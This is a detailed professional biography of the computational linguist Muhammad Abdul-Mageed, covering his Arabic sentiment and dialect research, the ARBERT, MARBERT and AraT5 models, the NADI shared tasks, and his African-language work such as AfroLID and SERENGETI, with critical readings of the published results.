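# Muhammad Abdul-Mageed: a professional biography

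## Indiana University and early work on Arabic opinion, to 2016

Muhammad Abdul-Mageed is a computational linguist who builds language technology for Arabic and for African languages. He is an associate professor at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. He also holds a Canada Research Chair there, a federally funded research professorship, in natural language processing (NLP), the use of computers to analyse and produce human language. He is also an adjunct associate professor at the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi.

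### Training and first posts

Abdul-Mageed took a master's in computational linguistics at Indiana University Bloomington, though the only source for that degree is his MBZUAI staff profile, *Muhammad Abdul-Mageed*. In 2015 he completed a dual PhD there in computational linguistics and information science. His own *Publications* page at the University of British Columbia lists his dissertation as *Subjectivity and Sentiment Analysis of Arabic as a Morphologically-Rich Language*.

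From 2010 to 2012 he was a visiting scholar at Columbia University's Center for Computational Learning Systems, according to UBC's hiring announcement, preserved in Librarianship.ca's *Jennifer Douglas and Muhammad Abdul-Mageed Join SLAIS the iSchool at UBC* (2016). The only source for a visit to George Washington University's computer science department is a speaker biography, The IA Conference's *Muhammad Abdul-Mageed*, which misprints the dates as "2015-2015". Mona Diab, his most frequent co-author in these years, worked at Columbia in 2011 and at George Washington by 2013, which probably explains both visits. After his doctorate he stayed at Indiana as a visiting assistant professor in 2015–2016, teaching social media mining, sentiment analysis, computer-mediated communication and Python. He started at UBC on 1 July 2016.

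His earliest work reflects the information science half of his degree and was about how people talk online. In 2008 he published a study of reader comments on Al Jazeera's Arabic site and, with the Indiana linguist Susan Herring, a comparison of the network's Arabic and English news. He also gave talks on how Wikipedia editors hedge when they disagree. In 2010 he published his first paper on automatically detecting opinion in Arabic, written with Mohammed Korayem of Indiana's School of Informatics and Computing.

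### One word, four pieces

For most of a decade he worked on subjectivity and sentiment analysis, which means deciding whether a text states a fact or an opinion and, if an opinion, whether it is positive, negative or neutral. A common method for English was to have a program learn which words occur in sentences with each label. This works tolerably well because English words change form little, so "write" usually appears as "write".

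Arabic is a morphologically rich language, meaning that one word can express what takes several words in English. In *Clitics in Arabic Language*, Alotaiby, Foda and Alkharashi (2010) give the example of *wsyktbwnhA* (transliterated letter for letter), a single written word meaning "and they will write it".

| Piece | Role | English |
|---|---|---|
| *w* | conjunction | and |
| *s* | future marker | will |
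| *yktbwn* | verb, with its subject built in | they write |
| *hA* | object pronoun | it |

Linguists call *w*, *s* and *hA* clitics, which are grammatically independent units that writers attach to a neighbouring word with no space or apostrophe. The verb's root is the three consonants k-t-b. Abdul-Mageed, Diab and Kübler (2013) explain in *ASMA* that one vowel pattern turns this root into "write" and another into "correspond". Further material marks person, gender, number and tense.

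A program that counts whole words treats *wsyktbwnhA* and *yktbwn* as unrelated, so what it learns from the first in training doesn't help it with the second in a new sentence. In 600 million words of Arabic newswire, Alotaiby and colleagues counted 2.2 million distinct words, compared with 1.26 million in the same amount of English. Splitting off the clitics cut the Arabic figure by 24.54%. Mourad and Darwish (2013), in *Subjectivity and Sentiment Analysis of Modern Standard Arabic and Arabic Microblogs*, put the number of possible Arabic word forms in the billions.

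No hand-labelled corpus can cover every Arabic word form. In *Not All Segments are Created Equal* (2017), Abdul-Mageed found that 44% of the distinct words in his development data, the sentences he set aside for tuning, never occurred in the training data. Splitting words into their pieces reduced the share to 23% when done by hand and 26% when done automatically.

Splitting can also go wrong, because an initial *w* may mean "and" or be the first letter of the word itself, as in *wld* ("boy"). The software that Alotaiby's team used wrongly removed the initial *A* as a prefix from words such as *Akvr* ("more") over 500,000 times.

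### The 2011 newswire system

For *Subjectivity and Sentiment Analysis of Modern Standard Arabic* (2011), Abdul-Mageed, Diab and Korayem first built a dataset because they knew of no opinion-labelled text in Modern Standard Arabic, the formal written language that Arab countries share. Two college-educated native speakers labelled 2,855 sentences from the Penn Arabic Treebank, a collection of news text in which linguists had already marked the parts of words and the grammar. They labelled each sentence according to its main purpose. "Mubarak stepped down" is objective, for example, but the same sentence with "the hateful dictator" added is subjective. They agreed on 88.06% of sentences. The finished dataset had 1,281 objective, 689 subjective-negative, 491 subjective-positive and 394 subjective-neutral sentences.

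The system used two support vector machines, programs that learn a boundary between two classes from labelled examples. The first separated objective from subjective sentences, then the second separated positive from negative ones; the team left out neutral sentences at this second stage. Both took sequences of one to four words as input. After splitting off clitics, the team tried three versions of each word: the form as it stood, its dictionary form, and its stem without inflections. They also added grammatical features (such as person, gender, number and tense), the article's topic area, a single stand-in for all rare words, and a lexicon of 3,982 adjectives that they had marked by hand as positive, negative or neutral.

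They scored the system with the F-measure, usually written F1. It combines precision (P), the share of the system's answers for a class that are right, with recall (R), the share of the true cases that it finds:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

F1 runs from 0 to 1, and researchers usually multiply it by 100. It is low if either precision or recall is low. A system that gives every sentence the same label scores well on that class only if the class is common, and scores zero on the other.

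The best subjectivity score on the test sentences was 71.54, compared with 55.13 for always guessing the more common class. The best sentiment score was 95.52, compared with 58.38 for the same baseline.

Accounting for morphology contributed only a small part of the improvement, although Abdul-Mageed and his coauthors wrote in their abstract that "explicitly accounting for the rich morphology" led to significantly better performance. In development runs, using stems instead of unprocessed word forms improved results by 1.2 points on subjectivity and about 4 on sentiment. Grammatical features added 0.15 and roughly 1 point, respectively. With both, the sentiment classifier still reached only 57.84, slightly worse than calling every sentence negative. Adding the adjective lexicon raised the score to 90.93, and the team acknowledged in their conclusion that the lexicon mattered most.

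There is also reason to discount the 95.52 because, as Abdul-Mageed, Kübler and Diab (2012) mention in *SAMAR*, the lexicon's adjectives came from the first four parts of the Treebank and the test sentences came from part one. The lexicon was therefore bound to cover the test set's adjectives far better than those of fresh text. Mourad and Darwish, at the Qatar Computing Research Institute, reused the corpus and the lexicon with a different classifier and different data splits, and got F1 scores of 76.8 on positive sentences and 82.9 on negative ones. An English lexicon that they had machine-translated did just as well. The setups differ too much for a strict comparison, but something near 80 looks like a safer estimate of what these methods could do on Arabic news.

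### AWATIF and the problem of labelling

Label quality limits how well a classifier can perform, and people do not readily agree on what counts as opinion. In *AWATIF* (2012), Abdul-Mageed and Diab set out to measure how much the instructions given to annotators matter. They supplemented the newswire sentences with text from seven web forums and from 30 Arabic Wikipedia talk pages, where editors argue over what an article should contain.

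They wrote two sets of guidelines. The simple set named three labels (positive, negative and neutral) and gave two examples of each. The longer set drew on linguistic theory and reflected Abdul-Mageed's earlier interest in manners on Wikipedia. Annotators learned that good news is not positive sentiment if the writer is merely reporting it. They also learned some politeness theory, under which a softened request ("could you kindly open the window for me?") counts as positive and a blunt one ("Do not delete the first paragraph") as negative. They were taught to watch for markers of certainty and attitude. For example, "Gaddafi has murdered hundreds of people" is neutral, but adding "unfortunately" and "definitely" makes it strongly negative. Annotators had to label from the author's point of view, whatever their own politics.

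Abdul-Mageed and Diab then compared trained annotators who used the long guidelines with an in-house annotator and paid workers on the crowdsourcing site Amazon Mechanical Turk, who used the simple ones. They measured agreement with kappa, a statistic where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With the long guidelines, pairs of annotators reached 0.82 on newswire and about 0.79 on the talk pages and forums. For the simple guidelines, they compared labels on 500 talk-page sentences with their own reference set. The in-house annotator scored 0.19 and the Mechanical Turk workers 0.065.

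They concluded that detailed guidelines help, and that trained annotators are slightly preferable to a crowd. The first conclusion is probably right, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of the guidelines well. The high kappas measure agreement between two annotators, while the low ones measure agreement between annotators and a reference set. If the reference labels followed the conventions of the long guidelines, annotators who had not been told that a blunt request counts as negative were unlikely to match them. In that case the low scores partly measure how much the conventions differ from an ordinary reader's sense of "negative", which is a different finding from the conclusion that guidelines help.

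Some of the text was hard to understand. Forum users quoted love poetry and classical religious idiom, and many educated speakers did not recognise the phrase *llh drk* as high praise.

### SAMAR: chat, tweets and forums

SAMAR, which Abdul-Mageed built with Diab and the Indiana computational linguist Sandra Kübler, extended the two-stage design from news to social media. The data were about 3,000 items each from an Egyptian chat room, Twitter, Wikipedia talk pages and web forums. Much of the text was in dialect, which has no standard spelling, and the available tool for splitting words had been trained only on formal news. The team also added classifier features for whether a tweet was in dialect, whether its author was a person or an organisation, and the author's gender.

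For each source, the table shows the accuracy (percentage of items classified correctly) that Abdul-Mageed and colleagues report for their best setting, and the accuracy of always choosing the more common class.

| Source | Subjectivity, baseline | Subjectivity, best | Sentiment, baseline | Sentiment, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 84.75 | 95.83 | 63.02 | 71.28 |
| Tweets | 61.59 | 72.52 | 56.45 | 65.87 |
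| Talk pages | 52.92 | 83.33 | 75.00 | 67.44 |
| Forums | 83.44 | 84.19 | 86.82 | 81.36 |

The authors say the forums were the only source where SAMAR failed to beat the baseline's accuracy on sentiment, but by their own figures it also failed on the Wikipedia talk pages. They suggest the talk pages were difficult because Wikipedia tells editors to discuss content and not each other, so editors express their feelings indirectly.

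The large subjectivity gains, for chat and talk pages, are more puzzling because the best systems have an F1 of zero on the objective class, meaning they identified no objective sentences correctly. Their accuracy therefore cannot exceed the share of subjective sentences in the test set, which was 52.92% for talk pages if the baseline is right. The reported accuracy of 83.33% must then come from a different set of test sentences, and the accompanying scores are exactly what a system would get by labelling every sentence subjective. The same is true for chat. The solid subjectivity result is for tweets, with a gain of about 11 points and respectable scores on both classes.

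Adding information about authors gave mixed results. Using gender and author type together raised sentiment accuracy on the talk pages by about 4 points. Marking tweets as dialect or standard lowered subjectivity accuracy by 3 points, even though the dialect tweets were subjective much more often. The researchers concluded that each source and task needed its own solution. A journal version appeared in *Computer Speech & Language* in 2014.

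### Splitting words further

The splitting tool in SAMAR removed clitics but left inflections attached. In 2013 the same three authors built ASMA, which separates both. It splits *wbHsnAthm* ("and by their virtues") into *w+b+Hsn+At+hm*, which stand for "and", "by", the stem, a plural ending and "their". To determine whether a new piece starts at a given letter, ASMA compares the six letters before it and the seven after with its training data and uses the most similar case. Abdul-Mageed and colleagues report that it segmented 98.34% of words correctly. On the data split used for a rival system, which relied on a hand-built dictionary and rules, ASMA scored 98.10% and the rival 98.85%.

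Abdul-Mageed used ASMA to test whether segmented words work better than whole words for classifying subjectivity and sentiment. He reported the figures in the 2017 workshop paper, by which time he was at UBC, and again in *Modeling Arabic Subjectivity and Sentiment in Lexical Space*, published in *Information Processing and Management* in 2019. The data were 4,350 newly labelled Treebank sentences. Moving from whole words to ASMA's segments raised average F1 on the test set from 60.55 to 66.57 for subjectivity and from 64.85 to 69.35 for sentiment. These are gains of 6.02 and 4.50 points, or about 10% and 7% in relative terms. The sentiment gain is fragile because the recall figures imply a test set of only 111 sentences, which makes it a difference of five correct answers. The subjectivity gain comes to about 27 sentences out of 449.

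In the 2017 paper, Abdul-Mageed tested whether every piece of a word is worth keeping. English systems often discard words like "the" and "from", so he tried removing the Arabic equivalents, the clitics and other grammatical pieces, and keeping only the content. Subjectivity F1 fell from 66.57 to 59.66, below even the whole-word score. According to his error analysis, this happened because negation, "if", "except" and first-person pronouns are all more common in opinionated sentences, and in Arabic many of them are among the pieces he had removed. For example, "it is surprising that" was reduced to "surprising", which is a weaker signal of opinion.

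He then kept only the grammatical pieces that were associated with one class in the training data. This raised the subjectivity score to 67.90, the paper's best test result on that task, but lowered the sentiment score to 63.97, slightly below the whole-word score. He interprets this as a real difference between the tasks, since grammatical pieces help identify whether someone is expressing an opinion but are less useful for identifying whether that opinion is positive or negative. One exception was "we" and "our", which were associated with positive sentences because the politicians in the news used them when praising their own side.

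Researchers have since largely replaced hand-built features of this kind with pretrained language models, which are neural networks trained first on large amounts of raw text. Abdul-Mageed was using these models in his papers by 2019.

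## The UBC group and its Arabic language models, 2016 to 2022

Abdul-Mageed joined UBC's School of Library, Archival and Information Studies, now the School of Information, as a tenure-track assistant professor of information and media studies. The school's hiring announcement on Librarianship.ca mentions his interest in creating more "social" machines. By January 2021 he held the post jointly with the Department of Linguistics. He is also an associate member of the computer science department and a founding member of CAIDA, UBC's centre for AI research. His UBC profile is the only source for these last two roles.

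He also founded a research group, now called the UBC Deep Learning and NLP Group. Its members signed a paper in January 2021 as the "Natural Language Processing Lab" and another in September 2021 under the current name.

### EmoNet: hashtags as labels

Abdul-Mageed was also a visiting scholar at the University of Pennsylvania from 2016 to 2018, according to the same profile. He published three papers with Lyle Ungar, a computer scientist there, in 2017 and 2018, all on emotion or empathy in social media.

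*EmoNet* (Abdul-Mageed and Ungar, 2017) addressed a problem Abdul-Mageed knew from Indiana, the shortage of labelled text. The shortage is worse for neural networks because they need far more labelled text. The paper used hashtags that Twitter users had already added as labels. Someone who ends a tweet with #jubilant, for example, has in effect labelled it as joyful. Researchers call the use of such labels distant supervision.

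They used the 24 emotions defined by the psychologist Robert Plutchik, who arranged them in eight families of three strengths each, such as serenity, joy and ecstasy. With the help of thesauri, they listed 665 hashtags for these emotions and collected about 250 million tweets from July 2009 to January 2017. They discarded most of the tweets, including retweets, tweets with links, tweets of under five words, tweets whose hashtags pointed to more than one emotion, and tweets in which the hashtag was not the last word. This left 1,608,233 tweets in English.

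Human annotation supported the last rule. Annotators judged that 61% of 5,584 tweets carried the emotion in their hashtag, compared with 90.57% of those with the hashtag at the end.

The classifier was a gated recurrent neural network, which processes a tweet one word at a time and keeps a running summary of it as a list of numbers, *h*. At word *t* it updates the summary like this:

h_t = z_t × h_(t−1) + (1 − z_t) × h̃_t

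Here h̃_t is a candidate for the new summary, computed from the current word and the old summary. The values in z_t lie between 0 and 1 and set how much of the old summary to keep. Training adjusts the network so that the final summary retains useful information from early in the tweet.

The network's average accuracy was 87.58%, and its F1 score was 87.47, compared with 62.10 for the best of four simpler classifiers. However, Abdul-Mageed and Ungar divided the 24 emotions by strength into three sets of eight and ran each set separately, so the network did not have to distinguish joy from ecstasy, for example. It also did badly on rare emotions. Its F1 score was 92.40 for joy, which had 330,738 tweets, but 38.89 for distraction, which had 617.

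They then pooled the three sets, ignored strength, and reported 95.68% accuracy on the eight families. This figure is hard to reconcile with the others. Tweets of middle strength (joy, fear, anger and so on) made up 49% of the data, and the network got about 82% of them right when it trained on that set alone. To reach 95.68% overall, it must have got at least 91% of them right after pooling. Yet Abdul-Mageed and Ungar report that adding training tweets from weaker or stronger emotions in the same family did not improve results.

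### Computing power

Abdul-Mageed's next models were much larger. Pretraining a language model means repeatedly adjusting its parameters, more than a hundred million numbers, as it processes billions of words. This takes chips that do many calculations at once, such as graphics processing units (GPUs).

The Canada Foundation for Innovation, which pays for research equipment, gave him two grants, according to UBC iSchool's *Dr. Abdul-Mageed receives CFI grants for Deep Learning Research Infrastructure*. One provided $190,451 for a deep learning project worth $228,499, and in-kind contributions covered the rest. The other, of $199,969, was for a literacy project that he led with the UBC psychologist Janet Werker.

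He also had access to Sockeye, a cluster with nearly 16,000 processor cores and 200 GPUs that researchers across UBC share. According to UBC Advanced Research Computing's *Dr. Muhammad Abdul-Mageed* (2021), he argued for this kind of investment as a member of the university's original research computing committee. He said in the same article that Sockeye gave him results in "weeks rather than months".

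His best-known Arabic models also depended on outside help. The group pretrained them on TPUs, AI chips that Google lent free of charge. ARBERT took about 16 days on one eight-core TPU, MARBERT about 40, and each of the three AraT5 models about 80. In these papers, the group thanked UBC for Sockeye but didn't say which part of the work ran on it. The group may have used it for fine-tuning and testing, which meant training several models on dozens of datasets.

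### ARBERT and MARBERT

Abdul-Mageed built these models with two colleagues, AbdelRahim Elmadany and El Moatez Billah Nagoudi. Both were postdoctoral fellows in the group in 2022, according to the UBC iSchool's news page, and Elmadany now describes himself as a research associate there. Abdul-Mageed is listed first on the ARBERT and MARBERT paper, and Nagoudi is listed first on the AraT5 and TURJUMAN papers. All three papers carry a note that the authors contributed equally, so the order of names is a poor guide to who did what.

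Abdul-Mageed, Elmadany and Nagoudi (2021), in *ARBERT & MARBERT*, followed the design of BERT, a language model from Google that learns by predicting hidden words:

1. A program cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and takes up to 128 of them at a time.
2. It selects 15% of the tokens, or about 19 out of 128. It replaces 80% of these with a blank and 10% with a random token, and leaves the other 10% as they are.
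3. The network predicts the original tokens from the words on both sides, and training adjusts its parameters to make the right answers more likely.

Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answers. Researchers then fine-tune the model for a task such as sentiment analysis by training it a little further on labelled examples.

This approach dropped most of the careful word-splitting of his Indiana years. The team removed vowel marks but used no Arabic grammar, and split words with a general-purpose algorithm that had a vocabulary of 100,000 word pieces. Google's multilingual BERT (mBERT) has only about 5,000 Arabic pieces and Facebook's XLM-R 14,000, so both tend to break Arabic words into smaller fragments.

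The two new models differ mainly in their training text. The team trained ARBERT on 61 gigabytes of books, news, Wikipedia and web pages, almost all in Modern Standard Arabic. For MARBERT, they sampled a billion tweets, each with at least three Arabic words, from a collection of about six billion. These tweets totaled 128 gigabytes and were written in Modern Standard Arabic and many dialects.

To compare models, they built a benchmark, ARLUE, from 42 datasets, including AWATIF and SAMAR. It covers sentiment, topic, dialect, the names of people and places, question answering, and a group of "social meaning" tasks such as detecting sarcasm or hate speech. The ARLUE score is an average that weights each group of tasks equally.

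| Model | Languages | Parameters | Arabic tokens in training | ARLUE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mBERT | 104 | 110 million | 153 million | 72.81 |
| AraBERT | Arabic | 135 million | 2.5 billion | 73.91 |
| XLM-R Base | 100 | 270 million | 2.9 billion | 75.09 |
| MARBERT | Arabic | 163 million | 15.6 billion | 75.99 |
| ARBERT | Arabic | 163 million | 6.5 billion | 76.07 |
| XLM-R Large | 100 | 550 million | 2.9 billion | 76.55 |
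| MARBERT-v2 | Arabic | 163 million | 29 billion | 77.40 |

The first MARBERT did poorly at question answering. The team thought this was because 128 tokens are too few to hold both a question and the passage containing its answer, so they trained the model further on formal text, 512 tokens at a time, and called the result MARBERT-v2. It was their only model to beat XLM-R Large overall, although it has less than a third as many parameters.

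The lead is only 0.85 points, and the scores behind it almost certainly include a copying error. The published development and test scores are identical to two decimal places for all seven models on regional dialects and for six of the seven on sentiment. Readers cannot work out the correct average from the paper.

The results on individual datasets are more convincing. MARBERT had an F1 of 90.89 on a dialect dataset covering 18 countries, compared with 82.73 for XLM-R Large. But on a standard dataset for finding names, it scored 80.64 and XLM-R Large scored 89.94. Training on tweets seems to have helped MARBERT with dialect and social media but hurt its performance elsewhere.

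### AraT5 and TURJUMAN

Models like BERT are good at labelling text but aren't designed to write it. To generate text, Nagoudi, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed (2021) used T5, another Google design, in *AraT5*. One half of T5's network encodes the input and the other half produces new text. In training, a program removes words from a sentence and leaves one marker in each gap, and the model writes the missing words.

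The group trained one version of AraT5 on 70 gigabytes of formal text, one on 178 gigabytes of tweets and one on both. They also built a second benchmark, ARGEN, with 59 test sets for tasks such as translation, summarising and writing headlines. AraT5 models did better than mT5, Google's multilingual T5, on 52 of the 59 test sets, although mT5 had been trained on about twice as much Arabic.

That tally slightly favors the three versions, since a win by any of them counted. On the 42 Arabic-to-English translation test sets, the formal version averaged 24.39 on BLEU, a 0-to-100 measure of how closely a translation's wording matches a human one. mT5 averaged 23.84, and the version trained on both kinds of text averaged 23.74.

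The tweet version came last of the four, even on dialect. This looks like the opposite of what happened with MARBERT, but the team had fine-tuned every model on translations of formal Arabic, which probably favoured the formal version. Training on tweets did help with Algerian posts that mix Arabic and French, where the tweet version scored 28.19 and mT5 scored 23.83.

Nagoudi and colleagues also reported a record ARLUE score of 77.52 and gave the previous best as 76.53. Their own earlier paper gives a score of 77.40, which would reduce the improvement from about one point to 0.12.

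TURJUMAN (Nagoudi, Elmadany and Abdul-Mageed, 2022) put AraT5 into a form that other people could install and use. The team fine-tuned the model on 96 AMD GPUs to translate from 20 languages into Modern Standard Arabic. The training sentences came from OPUS, a public collection of translations with many mistakes. One entry pairs the Arabic for "Germany" with "The annex to the present report". For languages where they could, the team scored each pair by similarity of meaning and kept those between 0.70 and 0.99, which removed mismatches and sentences copied without translation.

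TURJUMAN beat the other systems on 13 of 20 languages. It scored 31.68 BLEU from Russian and 25.46 from English, but 4.39 from Yoruba and 0.29 from Tamashek, a Berber language, for which there were at most a few thousand training pairs. The group said it intended TURJUMAN as a public starting point, not to give the best possible translations, because it knew of no other public tool for translating into Arabic.

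Users can also choose how the program picks each word. The simplest method always takes the most probable next word, while others sample among the likely ones to give several paraphrases of the same sentence. Sampling can introduce errors, and in one of the paper's examples, a Russian headline about a sharp rise in grain prices came out in Arabic as one about a sharp fall in ammonia prices.

The paper won the best paper award at OSACT5, a workshop on open-source Arabic tools, in June 2022.

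### NADI, from tweets to speech

Abdul-Mageed published a dataset of city-level Arabic dialects in 2018. Two years later he started a yearly competition, Nuanced Arabic Dialect Identification (NADI), with Chiyu Zhang of UBC, Houda Bouamor of Carnegie Mellon University in Qatar and Nizar Habash of New York University Abu Dhabi. NADI is a shared task, in which all teams work on the same problem with the same data.

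*NADI 2020* (Abdul-Mageed, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) asked teams to identify which of 21 countries a tweet came from, and then which of 100 provinces. Both tasks were very hard. The best F1 on this data before MARBERT was 26.78 for countries and 6.06 for provinces, and MARBERT raised these only to 29.14 and 6.28.

The 2021 edition had separate tasks for standard and dialectal Arabic. *NADI 2022* (Abdul-Mageed, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) added a sentiment analysis task. The winners scored 75.16 on it, while the best score for identifying the country of a dialect was still only 27.06. *NADI 2023* (Abdul-Mageed, Elmadany and colleagues, 2023) added translation from dialect into standard Arabic.

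The fifth edition, *NADI 2024* (Abdul-Mageed, Keleg and colleagues, 2024), allowed a sentence to belong to several dialects. The earlier rule of one dialect per sentence probably accounts for some of the earlier low scores. A short tweet can be perfectly good Arabic in five countries, but a system that picked the wrong one of the five got no credit.

NADI switched from text to speech in 2025. Sullivan, Talafha and colleagues, among them Abdul-Mageed, Habash, Zhang and Elmadany, ran the seventh edition and described it in *NADI 2026* (2026). Bouamor, who had co-written the papers on all five text editions, was not an author of this one. Twenty-one teams took part in five tasks, two of which had several parts.

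Most of the speech recognition results use word error rate:

WER = (S + D + I) / N

S is the number of words the system gets wrong, D is the number it leaves out, I is the number it wrongly adds, and N is the number of words in the correct transcript.

| Task in 2026 | Measure | Best score | Team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing low-quality audio | word error rate (lower is better) | 43.24% | Wifaq |
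| Transcribing mixed dialects | word error rate (lower is better) | 44.22% | Salesteq |
| Identifying a speaker's dialect | accuracy | 56.15% | Thakaa |
| Translating speech into English | BLEU | 14.19 | Sense |
| Recognising what a Tunisian speaker wants | F1 | 76.86 | Lynx |
| Extracting details from Tunisian speech | concept error rate (lower is better) | 59.53% | Aslema |

Another transcription task used Tunisian speech with a lot of French and English. Abjad AI won, and the top three teams were within 0.12 points of each other. Their error rates were probably around 15%, since Sullivan and colleagues say that ignoring spelling variants of one letter removed 0.29 points, or about 2% of the errors.

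The dialect result depends heavily on the test recordings. The organisers' own system was right 81.19% of the time on speech like its training data and 28.70% on the new recordings.

Only one team, KAND CA, entered the task of generating dialect speech, and the organisers' baseline beat it on all five automatic measures. The organisers questioned this result because their baseline pronounced every dialect in much the same way, close to the standard language, and none of the measures penalised it for that. They concluded that human listeners need to judge the speech.

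### Larger models since 2022

One of the 2026 winners, Lynx, still used MARBERT-v2 as a filter. For most purposes, however, the field now uses large generative models, which can hold a conversation and follow instructions without fine-tuning for each task. The first Jais model appeared in 2023, followed by others such as AceGPT, ALLaM and Fanar.

*Jais 2* (Jais Team, 2026) describes a model that covers 17 dialects and has 70 billion parameters, about 430 times as many as MARBERT. MBZUAI and the companies Cerebras and Inception developed it and trained it on more than 600 billion tokens of Arabic, roughly 20 times as much as AraT5 had, and on a much larger amount of English, mathematics and code. The UBC models of 2021 and 2022 are now mainly of historical interest, apart from small tasks like the one Lynx uses MARBERT-v2 for.

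### The Canada Research Chair

On 2 June 2022 the federal government announced 119 new and renewed Canada Research Chairs. One went to Abdul-Mageed, then an assistant professor, for natural language processing and machine learning. UBC lists the chair as Tier 2, the level for emerging researchers.

According to UBC Faculty of Arts' *New and renewed Canada Research Chairs in the Faculty of Arts* (2022), Abdul-Mageed and his group are developing methods to build "sustainable, equitable, and socially responsible machines" for people from diverse backgrounds. This broad description does not mention Arabic or any other language.

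UBC's announcements give no end date for the chair. Tier 2 chairs normally last five years and are renewable once, so a first term that began in 2022 would end in 2027. Abdul-Mageed is on leave from UBC until January 2027, but he still lists the chair as an affiliation in *NADI 2026*. In that paper he also thanks the Canada Research Chairs programme, the Canada Foundation for Innovation and Sockeye.

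## Work on African languages with Ife Adebara, 2021 to 2026

Alongside his work on Arabic models, Abdul-Mageed began working on other African languages. His main collaborator was Ife Adebara, a doctoral student in his group who had studied linguistics at the University of Ibadan in Nigeria, then computer science at the University of Birmingham and Simon Fraser University (SFU). In 2021 they wrote a paper with Miikka Silfverberg on translating Yoruba, a Nigerian language, into English.

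Adebara had finished her PhD under Abdul-Mageed by February 2025, when SFU's *Ife Adebara to present research as part of the Spring Series Colloquia* (2025) quoted her account of it. She is now an assistant professor at the University of Alberta and a co-founder of the company EqualyzAI, according to *Ife Adebara*, her profile at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute (Amii). The profile credits her with leading the development of AfroLID and SERENGETI, the group's best-known African-language systems. Consistent with this, both papers list Adebara first and Abdul-Mageed third, with a note that she and Elmadany contributed equally.

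### The argument for Afrocentric NLP

In *Towards Afrocentric NLP for African Languages*, Adebara and Abdul-Mageed (2022) argued that researchers have developed most language technology in Western societies and around Indo-European languages. They proposed an "Afrocentric" approach, in which the needs of African communities would determine which tools researchers build and how they build, test and release them. The paper left out Arabic because it is spoken in both Africa and Asia and already has a sizeable research community.

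Much of the paper is about features that standard methods neglect, especially tone. In about 80% of African languages, pitch can change a word's meaning or grammar. In Yoruba, *igbá* is a calabash, *igba* is 200, *ìgbà* is time and *ìgbá* is a garden egg. In Akan, a change of pitch turns "Ama sleeps here" into "Ama is sleeping here". Hausa spelling leaves tone out, so readers must use context to tell "he went" from "he may go". Karaboro, a language of Burkina Faso, marks the tone of plurals with a hyphen at the end of the word, and a program that strips punctuation would delete it.

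It isn't obvious what a system should do with tone marks. When Adebara and Abdul-Mageed removed them, translation from Bambara into English hardly changed, but translation from Yoruba got significantly worse.

Many African languages also use two verbs where English uses one. In Yoruba, "believe" is *gbà gbó* (literally "receive hear"), and "believe it" is *gbà á gbó*, with "it" between the two verbs. Methods that pair single words across languages have trouble with this. In languages with vowel harmony, only certain vowels can occur together in a word. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed suggested that spelling checkers could use this to catch errors.

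They titled the section on language policy "No Literacy, No NLP". Schools in much of Africa teach in English, French or Portuguese, and many educated people cannot read or write their own first language. Nigeria officially recognizes only three of its 512 Indigenous languages. Some broadcasters read the news in local languages but archive only the English version. All this leaves little text for an NLP system to learn from.

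The available text is often of poor quality. Adebara and Abdul-Mageed checked the Yoruba part of FLORES-101, a widely used translation test, and found error rates of 12.4% for tone marks and 5.29% for spelling. They asked governments to teach Indigenous languages for longer and to use and archive them in public life. They asked researchers to build language identification tools, work with linguists and native speakers, respect communities' control over their data, and put health and education first.

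The strongest objection is that broad multilingual models may work as well or better for these languages. A model trained on hundreds of languages can learn what tone marks do from the text itself and apply what it learns from one language to related ones. Large companies also have far more data and computing power than a university group. Abdul-Mageed's Arabic models had done well after he dropped most of the grammar he used at Indiana, and his African systems have no explicit rules for tone or vowel harmony either. The group followed its own advice mainly in how it handled data, collecting it by hand and cleaning it very lightly to keep details such as tone marks.

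### AfroLID

A program that gathers text from the web has to identify the language of each page, and existing tools covered few African languages. Adebara, Elmadany and colleagues (2022) built *AfroLID* to identify 517 languages and varieties from 50 countries. They collected 100 million sentences from newspapers, government and health documents, religious texts, blogs and existing datasets. Native speakers checked samples in 13 languages and almost always agreed with the labels, but the team had no native speakers to check most of the other languages.

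They trained a network of about 200 million parameters from scratch on up to 5,000 sentences per language and tested it on 100 per language. Splitting the text into word pieces gave the best average F1, 95.95, compared with 89.04 for whole words and 81.20 for single characters. On the 88 languages that an older tool called Franc also covered, AfroLID averaged 91.63 and Franc 74.81.

AfroLID did badly on some widely spoken languages, with an F1 of 67 for Xhosa and only 50 for Zulu. About 70% of its errors on ten South African languages were confusions with another South African language, and a further 16% were with close relatives from neighbouring countries. It also labelled 7% of Cameroonian Pidgin sentences as Nigerian Pidgin. It scored 100 on both Vai and Coptic, which each have a script to themselves.

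AfroLID did much worse on tweets. The team ran it on 6,940 tweets from Africa whose language Twitter had marked as undefined, and native speakers checked the ones AfroLID labelled as Yoruba, Hausa or Nigerian Pidgin. Excluding tweets in mixed languages, only 114 of the 377 labels were right. AfroLID has no label for English or French and assigns every text an African language, which probably explains many of the mistakes.

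### SERENGETI

Adebara, Elmadany and colleagues (2022) then pretrained *SERENGETI*, a language model, on 42 gigabytes of text in 517 African languages and ten of the world's most widely spoken languages. Earlier pretrained models covered 31 African languages between them. The best version of *SERENGETI* uses the design of Facebook's XLM-R and has 278 million parameters.

The team tested it on 20 datasets for tasks such as finding names, classifying news and detecting sentiment. The table gives the average F1 over all 20.

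| Model | African languages in training | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R | 8 | 76.91 |
| mBERT | 4 | 77.85 |
| AfriBERTa | 11 | 80.37 |
| Afro-XLMR | 17 | 81.09 |
| SERENGETI | 517 | 82.44 |

SERENGETI clearly beat the two general models, but Afro-XLMR, a version of XLM-R with extra training on African languages, came within 1.35 points of it. About half of that gap comes from one small dataset of Yoruba names, on which SERENGETI scored 71.25 and Afro-XLMR 58.48. The group reported wins on 11 datasets, but the main model won only eight of them, and two sister models won the other three. AfriBERTa, which was trained on less than one gigabyte of text, was the best at sorting Hausa and Yoruba news by topic. Both general models beat SERENGETI on questions about Swahili passages.

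These 20 datasets cover only about 30 languages. For nearly all of the 517 languages, the only test was whether SERENGETI could identify the language after further training. It did so better than AfroLID, with an F1 of 97.41, but a model that can identify a language may not be useful for other tasks in it.

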